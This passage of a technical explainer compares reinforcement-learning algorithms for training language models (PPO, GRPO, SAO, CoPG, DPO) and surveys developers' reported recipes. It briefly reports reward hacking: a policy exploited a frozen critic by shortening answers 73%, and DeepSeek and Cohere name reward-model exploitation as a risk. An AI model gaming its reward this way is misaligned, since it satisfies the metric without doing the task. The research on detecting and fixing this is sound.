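On mathematics, PPO clearly outperforms GRPO only when batches are very small. At 256 completions per batch, the best version of PPO leads by less than a point. At 1,024 and above, GRPO ties with lightly bootstrapped PPO and beats the heavily bootstrapped version. On terminal tasks, the best version of PPO still leads by 5.9 points at 512 completions per batch, but the lead disappears at 2,048.

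These results help explain why PPO did poorly in *Back to Basics*. *Back to Basics* used at least 512 prompts per step, and replies in the Llama runs averaged well under 100 tokens. With so much data for such short replies, there was probably little noise for a critic to remove, while the critic's own errors remained. This would also explain why the critic did no better than a running average once PPO stopped bootstrapping. But Wei and colleagues didn't measure noise with a learned reward model, so this explanation is an extrapolation.

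Bootstrapping seems unnecessary. On the control tasks, PPO with $\lambda = 1$ scored within 0.004 (on a scale from 0 to 1) of PPO with $\alpha = 1.5$ at every batch size. If that holds for language models, developers who want a critic can fix $\lambda$ at 1 and tune one fewer setting.

### When the critic pays for itself

Each PPO run uses more compute than a GRPO run with the same batch size, so Wei and colleagues also compared scores at equal compute. PPO with 128 completions per batch scored about as well on terminal tasks as GRPO with 512 (33.8 vs. 32.9) but used 91 H100 GPU-hours instead of 342. With 2,048 completions per batch, the algorithms tied, and GRPO used 18–29% less compute.

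The 91 GPU-hours exclude pretraining the critic, which took about 50 more and was done once for all the PPO runs on terminal tasks. A developer planning only one run would need about 141 GPU-hours in total, still well under half of GRPO's 342. The estimates also exclude the CPUs that run the agents' commands. Including them would increase PPO's advantage at small batch sizes, because PPO needs fewer attempts.

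Such savings are possible because generation takes up most of the time in agent training. It took about 80% of GRPO's GPU time in the terminal runs. *PEARL* (2026), which describes a training system, reports that generation took 81.8% of the running time for an 8-billion-parameter programming agent, even with four times as many GPUs assigned to generation as to training. When attempts take this much compute to generate, training a second model to learn more from each one can be worthwhile. It is less worthwhile on mathematics problems, where GRPO with 1,024 completions per batch had the highest average score of any run that used as little compute.

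The experiments cover only one 3-billion-parameter model and one 4-billion-parameter model. The terminal results come from a single training run per setting, so their error bars show variation between repeated evaluations but not between training runs. Every batch size used the same policy learning rate and number of updates, although a larger batch may work best with a higher learning rate. With a batch of 4, GRPO had only two completions to compare for each problem.

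PPO's critic also saw the correct answer and a worked solution for each mathematics problem, and the hidden tests for each terminal task, none of which the policy saw. On mathematics this made little difference, since training with a critic that lacked this information gave a five-benchmark average within 0.3 points. The team didn't repeat that check on terminal tasks, where PPO's lead was largest. In preference training there is usually no correct answer to show the critic.

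### One attempt per prompt

A critic has another advantage when training agents. As explained in the section on costs, GRPO can't use any completion in a group until the slowest one finishes. An agent may spend an hour on one attempt at a programming task and a few minutes on another, and by the time the group is complete, the policy has changed since the faster attempts were generated.

In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) generate one completion per prompt and train on it as soon as it is done. Their method, SAO, computes the baseline with a critic, whereas GRPO computes it from a group of completions for the same prompt. SAO also ignores any token whose probability has moved outside set limits since the policy generated it. PPO's clipping is looser and still trains on some tokens whose probability has changed a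 lot.

The team trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, with 128 completions per batch. For mathematics, the team first fine-tuned the model on examples. The first two columns show results on mathematics with Python access, and the last shows the share of real software problems solved.

| Training | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | SWE-Bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80.4 | 53.3 | 23.0 |
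| GRPO | 84.2 | 54.8 | not reported |
| GRPO with SAO's token limits | 93.5 | 70.8 | 27.0 |
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 | 29.8 |
| One completion, running-average baseline | 79.8 | 55.3 | not reported |

Ordinary GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps. The stricter token limits prevented this collapse and accounted for most of the improvement over ordinary GRPO. Switching from groups to single completions with a critic raised scores by about 4 points on mathematics and 2.8 on software.

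The result in the last row counts most against the simplest algorithms. When the average of the last eight rewards for each problem replaced the critic, the model performed about as well after training as before. In *Back to Basics*, REINFORCE with a running average did as well as training with a critic. Both results can be right, because replies in *Back to Basics* were only one or two sentences long, while the limit here was 128,000 tokens.

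SAO's critic also needs care. The team updates it twice for every policy update and keeps its attention layers frozen. When those layers were not frozen, SAO's score on AIME 2025 fell to 90.6, below GRPO's score with the same token limits, although its score on BeyondAIME barely changed. A developer who gets the critic slightly wrong may do no better than with GRPO. Still, SAO worked at scale in the training of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

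One test was closer to preference training. A language model judged whether short pieces of writing were good and had the preferred style, and the team changed the preferred style twice during training. SAO adapted faster than a version that used a running average of the last 128 rewards, which still reflected the old style for a while. The test didn't include GRPO or RLOO, whose baselines would have adapted immediately. Hou and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to RLHF without agents, smaller models or shorter completions.

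*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) gives a little more reason to expect some transfer. It combines several fixes to the critic, such as keeping its predictions within the range of possible rewards and training it on actual outcomes. With one completion per prompt, this method matched or beat group-based methods on mathematics and on tasks rewarded using grading rubrics. Rubric-based rewards are more like a reward model's judgments than answer checks are. But the comparison gave each method the same number of completions and did not account for the critic's extra compute and memory. Another method, *Li2SAO* (2026), goes back to using both a critic and group comparisons.

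### A critic in place of the reward

A critic that learns to predict whether an answer will be correct could also replace the program that checks the answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Unlocking the Critic* with a 4-billion-parameter model. They trained a policy and critic with PPO on mathematics, froze the critic, and continued training the policy with the critic's predictions as the only reward.

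After 300 further steps, the policy averaged 41.1% across four benchmarks, compared with 41.8% for ordinary PPO. Both started from 40.0%, so neither gained much, and their similar scores are weak evidence about whether the frozen critic is as good as a real check. The frozen critic more clearly reduced training compute. It can score unfinished answers, so the team could cut completions off at 4,096 tokens, even though this left about half incomplete. With that limit, 300 steps took 264 GPU-hours instead of 327. That comparison leaves out the compute used to prepare the critic, which required about 560,000 completions with checked answers.

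Li, Li and colleagues also suggest that PPO is unstable on long reasoning because it takes several gradient steps on each batch. In their early runs, training broke down when they took between 2 and 16 steps per batch. When they took a single step on the full batch, training, including the critic's, was stable for hundreds of steps. Yue and colleagues' failed PPO run took 16 steps per batch, which fits this explanation. However, VAPO seems to have taken just as many and remained stable, so reusing batches can't be the whole explanation. A developer can easily avoid both suspected causes by training the critic first and using each batch once.

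When a critic replaced the checker, the policy exploited its scores, a familiar problem in RLHF. The critic scored longer answers lower even when they were equally correct, and a policy trained on the raw scores shortened its answers by 73% within 100 steps. Training became stable only after the team corrected the scores for length and reduced them to pass or fail. A policy can't exploit a critic this way if the critic only supplies a baseline, because raising the critic's predictions doesn't increase the policy's reward.

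## What AI developers report using

Among developers who publish their training methods, PPO has gone from the usual choice to a rare one. OpenAI used it for InstructGPT in 2022, and Meta used it for Llama 2 in 2023. Most developers of open models in 2025 and 2026 used DPO, GRPO or a close relative, and trained no critic. These reports are observational evidence, because developers seldom retrain the same model with another algorithm for comparison.

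### From PPO to DPO and GRPO

Developers gave little reason for choosing PPO in their early reports. Ouyang and colleagues followed OpenAI's earlier language projects, and Meta's Llama 2 team called PPO the standard in the field. The Llama 2 team used only best-of-n fine-tuning for most rounds of RLHF and added PPO only late in the process.

Meta chose DPO over PPO for Llama 3 in 2024 after testing both. It found that DPO took less compute on large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. Meta didn't publish scores for PPO, so outsiders can't judge how well the team had tuned it.

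The non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained its 7- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models with DPO on preferences and then with PPO on verifiable rewards. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it replaced PPO with GRPO. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that this removed the need for a reward model. A program was already checking the answers, so the reward model had probably served only to initialize PPO's critic.

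The table covers these models and some later ones. A dash means that there was no such stage or that the entry is unknown.

| Model | Date | Preferences | Reasoning | Critic | Stated reason, where known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 2022 | PPO | – | Yes | Followed earlier OpenAI projects |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | Best-of-n fine-tuning, then PPO | – | Yes | PPO was the standard |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | Best-of-n fine-tuning, then DPO | – | No | Less compute, better at following instructions |
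| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 2024 | REINFORCE | – | No | – |
| OLMo 2, 7B and 13B | 2024 | DPO | PPO | Yes | – |
| OLMo 2, 32B | 2025 | DPO | GRPO | No | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | GRPO | GRPO | No | Saves the cost of a critic |
| Command A | 2025 | SRPO, IPO and CoPG | CoPG for code | No | SRPO scored best of four offline losses |
| Qwen3 | 2025 | RL with several kinds of reward | GRPO | No | – |
| Magistral (Mistral) | 2025 | – | GRPO | No | – |
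| Kimi K2 | 2025 | RL with self-critique | RL with a mean-reward baseline | No | – |
| Olmo 3 | 2025 | DPO | Modified GRPO | No | DPO helped where imitation no longer did |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2026 | GRPO with the model as judge | GRPO | No | Adapted from the previous version |
| GLM-5.2 | 2026 | – | SAO | Yes | Trains on each attempt as soon as it ends |

Of the nine models from 2025 and 2026, only GLM-5.2, trained for long agent tasks, had a critic.

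*论文专题讲解:Kimi K2* (2025), a Chinese-language guide to recent models, summarises Qwen3's method as four stages of post-training with GRPO and distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one. Nvidia used REINFORCE for its Nemotron model, the closest match in the table to what Ahmadian and colleagues recommended. Lambert cites Nvidia's work alongside *Back to Basics* as evidence that REINFORCE and RLOO work in practice.

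### What Cohere did with its own advice

Most of the *Back to Basics* team worked at Cohere, so Cohere's models are a natural place to look for RLOO. The company's report on a 111-billion-parameter model, *Command A* (2025), describes a related algorithm, contrastive policy gradient (CoPG). For two completions of a prompt, CoPG minimises

$$\big(R_1-R_2\big)^2,\qquad R_i=r(x,y_i)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}$$

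RLOO treats the penalised rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ as fixed numbers. CoPG differentiates through the policy's probabilities inside them, so each step moves the policy along

$$2\beta\,(R_1-R_2)\,\nabla_\theta\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)\big]$$

This is RLOO's update for two completions, multiplied by $4\beta$. On fresh completions, then, the two algorithms are the same apart from a constant.

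CoPG can also train on old completions or on ones another model wrote. Under the best policy for the KL-penalised objective, every completion of a prompt has the same penalised reward, and CoPG's loss is zero exactly when these penalised rewards are equal. In the earlier example with four completions and $\beta=0.5$, the shared value is about 0.62. A developer can therefore train a model to equalise the penalised rewards on any scored dataset, without clipping, probability ratios or a critic.

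Cohere used CoPG offline for code and tool use. In the last stage of training it used CoPG online, with two completions per prompt and a reward model trained on human preferences. This is good evidence that something very close to RLOO works in a commercial model. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives two reasons for choosing CoPG over PPO: it uses less memory and is less sensitive to hyperparameters. These reasons explain the choice, but the claim about sensitivity would need a hyperparameter sweep to support it.

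For offline training on preferences, Cohere compared four losses on instruction following, including DPO, the simplest and best-known loss of this kind. It chose self-improving robust preference optimisation (SRPO), which trains the policy alongside a second policy that tries to improve its answers. The aim is for the first policy to give answers that the second can't improve. On safety, DPO and IPO did about equally well, and Cohere picked IPO.

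### Preference training with less human preference in it

Where the table lists "DPO", the comparisons may not come from people. For *Olmo 3* (2025), Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues built 200,000 pairs for their reasoning model. In each pair, the preferred completion came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The team assumed that the larger model's answer was better, and nobody judged the individual pairs.

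They did this because imitating the larger model's answers had stopped helping. Further supervised fine-tuning on those answers lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO on the same answers, each paired with a bad one, raised it to 72.9 because the model learned from the contrast.

The team also tested DPO and reinforcement learning separately and together on the 7-billion-parameter model:

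| Training after SFT | Average over ten benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 70.1 |
| DPO | 72.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, 1,000 steps | 71.9 |
| DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

The scores come from single runs, so the gap between 72.7 and 71.9 may be chance. Still, the combination of DPO and online training, which Ai2 uses, did better than either stage alone. This suggests that developers often don't need to choose between them.

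DeepSeek has changed how it handles preferences more than it has changed its algorithm. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reconstructs the history of DeepSeek-R1 from the company's report. DeepSeek avoided a learned reward model in the reasoning experiment R1-Zero because, as the paper quotes, such a model "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale training. The team also gave up on rewarding individual reasoning steps, because steps are hard to define and judge. The final R1 model still used reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

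By *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek had dropped the single-score reward model. For tasks that a program can't check, the policy itself judges completions against written rubrics, and DeepSeek trains it with reinforcement learning to judge well. The team reports that this needs only a small, varied set of human annotations. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 also learned partly from its own critiques, in what *Kimi K2* (2025) calls a joint reinforcement-learning stage.

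These recipes are therefore weaker evidence than they seem about how to learn from human preferences. They show that critic-free algorithms work with rule-based checks, rubric judgments and synthetic pairs. Command A is closer to the RLHF in *Back to Basics*, because Cohere trained a Bradley–Terry reward model partly on human ratings and then optimised against it.

### Fewer parts in the loss

Even the losses have not clearly become simpler. Ettinger and colleagues list seven changes to GRPO for Olmo 3. Two of them remove something, namely the KL penalty (and with it the need for a reference model) and the division by the standard deviation. Another gives every token equal weight instead of averaging within each completion.

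The other four are additions. The team raises the upper clipping limit, discards groups in which every completion earned the same reward, and keeps generating until enough useful groups have replaced them. To correct for small differences between the probabilities calculated during generation and during training, the team also multiplies the loss by the ratio of the two probabilities, up to a cap, which is one more number to choose.

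Moonshot used a different method for Kimi K1.5 and K2. According to *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), the method uses the mean reward for a prompt as the baseline in its loss and regularly resets the reference model to the current policy. The paper's guarantee that training reaches a near-optimal policy depends on those resets. Xu and colleagues had earlier found that updating the reference model during training was useful in PPO too.

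The common thread is the missing critic. Beyond that, developers keep adding and removing small parts, and they don't agree on which.

### More stages around it

The whole training process has become longer. InstructGPT had three stages. For Command A, Cohere started with one instruction-tuned model and used supervised fine-tuning to train six specialists from it. These covered code, safety, mathematics, languages other than English, long documents and answering from retrieved text. Cohere averaged their weights into one model, trained six new specialists from that model with preference or reward data, and averaged the new specialists' weights.

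In a final "polishing" phase, Cohere fine-tuned the model on the best of its four completions for each prompt, then alternated between SRPO and online CoPG until human ratings stopped improving. Cohere found that alternating reduced both regressions and exploitation of the reward model.

Other developers also train specialists and combine them. According to *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026), this is because training one model on many domains at once gives sparse signals and lets the domains interfere with each other. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) reports that joint GRPO training on several domains made a company's in-house model worse at following strict instructions, since it could follow them less strictly and still earn reward in other domains. The team ran GRPO three times separately and merged the results.

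DeepSeek used merging by distillation for V4, in place of the mixed reinforcement-learning stage of its previous version. The student writes its own completions, and specialist teachers supply the probabilities that they would have given each token. The loss is

$$\sum_i w_i\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{E_i}\big)$$

where $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist $i$ and $w_i$ its weight. DeepSeek used more than ten teachers. *Kimi K3*, a set of outside research notes on Moonshot's 2026 model, describes a similar plan with nine specialists, each for a particular domain and level of reasoning effort.

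Distillation restores the feedback on individual tokens that GRPO lacks. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the token's log-ratio is $\ln 2$, about 0.69, and training raises the student's probability for that token. Earlier methods used this log-ratio as the token's advantage in an ordinary reinforcement-learning loss. DeepSeek found the estimates noisy and training often unstable, so it compares the two models' probabilities over the entire vocabulary instead.

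No method of combining skills is clearly best. In *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026), merging took almost no compute once the specialist models were trained. Mixed training needed no specialists, but its results depended on how the team divided the data. Distillation converged fastest but took the most compute overall, and the teachers' ability limited the student's.

### Did the complexity disappear or move?

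GRPO removes some of PPO's complexity by dropping the critic and its settings. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) shows the limits of this simplification. GRPO and PPO differ inside the learner, the program that updates the weights. Both also need a separate system to generate completions, check them, coordinate the machines and send new weights to the generators.

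Most of the new machinery therefore exists because developers now train models on far more than short chat replies. For Olmo 3, Ai2 checked mathematics with a symbolic algebra program, ran code against tests on a cloud service, used separate functions to check whether responses followed instructions, and had a language model grade chat replies. DeepSeek built a platform that runs hundreds of thousands of isolated environments at once, where agents can execute programs. Developers would still need all of this if they brought back the critic.

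A smaller part of the complexity did move, as a direct result of comparing completions in groups. Two of Olmo 3's seven changes find and replace groups whose rewards are all equal. Because completions are compared in groups, RadixArk's Miles training system has to schedule, store and discard data one group at a time. Its storage buffer drops a group if generation timed out, if a filter rejects it (typically because all its rewards are equal), or if the weights that produced it are older than a limit the developer has to choose.

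Errors in this machinery can bias training just as a bad critic can. DeepSeek's scheduler may interrupt generation at any time to free GPUs for other work. If unfinished completions were restarted from scratch, the data would contain too many short ones, because those are more likely to finish before an interruption, and the model would learn to write shorter answers. Changing the loss would not have revealed this problem. DeepSeek avoids it by recording every token as the model generates it and resuming where it stopped.

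Tuning has also moved from the loss, which has few settings, to the training recipe around it, which has many. Cohere chose the weights for merging its specialist models by hand, guided by about 500 evaluation metrics, and found that merging took little compute but evaluating each merged model took a lot. To keep CoPG stable on code, it also had to start from a merged model, mix in ordinary supervised steps, and average the final weights with the earlier ones.

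Ettinger and colleagues write that they still have to run several experiments to find good hyperparameters for each base model, because the theory is underdeveloped. Their sweep of four learning rates for supervised fine-tuning alone used about 37,000 GPU-hours. One DPO run used at most about 1,150 GPU-hours, whereas the extended reinforcement-learning run for Olmo 3.1 used about 113,000.

### What adoption can show

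A successful release proves that a method can work at scale. Ai2 continued its 32-billion-parameter run for 2,300 steps without a critic or KL penalty, and performance was still improving when it stopped for lack of compute. This is strong evidence that large-scale training doesn't need all of PPO's safeguards. GLM-5.2 is equally strong evidence that training with a critic can work on a 750-billion-parameter model.

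A developer's choice of algorithm doesn't show that the alternatives would have done worse, because developers rarely test them. Ettinger and colleagues found reinforcement-learning experiments too slow and expensive to compare all the algorithmic choices, so they tried new ideas mainly on mathematics. They developed the data mixture on the 7-billion-parameter model and reused it for the larger one. DeepSeek kept V4's GRPO settings close to those of its earlier models. Both decisions are sensible, but neither provides a comparison of GRPO with PPO.

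Ai2 chose DPO followed by a version of GRPO for Olmo 3, and a lack of PPO expertise is unlikely to explain that choice. The team includes Hamish Ivison, whose 2024 experiments favoured PPO over DPO, and Costa Huang, who led the work on PPO's implementation details. The team's reasons could include cost and available code as well as performance.

Developers also borrow from one another's papers and code, so the number who use a method overstates how many have tested it independently. Ettinger and colleagues describe dropping the KL penalty as common practice and cite other developers who had done it, though they add that doing so caused them no instability. In *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), the Chinese video company Kuaishou used GSPO, which the Qwen team had introduced the year before, for the general reinforcement-learning stage.

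Developers may also choose a method for convenience. The developers of *K2-Horizon* (2026), another family of open models, trained separate specialists partly because this was easier to organise and avoided the work of stabilising joint training. These reasons are legitimate and support the claim that simpler methods are easier to use, but they don't show that the resulting models are better.

The record also leaves out most of the largest developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish long accounts of their models' capabilities and safety tests, but they seldom name the algorithm used in training. Developers that release their weights don't always describe their training either. Cohere released the weights of its next flagship in *Introducing Command A+* (2026), but its documentation mentioned only supervised fine-tuning and "reinforcement learning (RL) techniques". The published recipes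 therefore come mainly from developers of open models, who may care more about the memory a critic takes up than a company with more hardware does.
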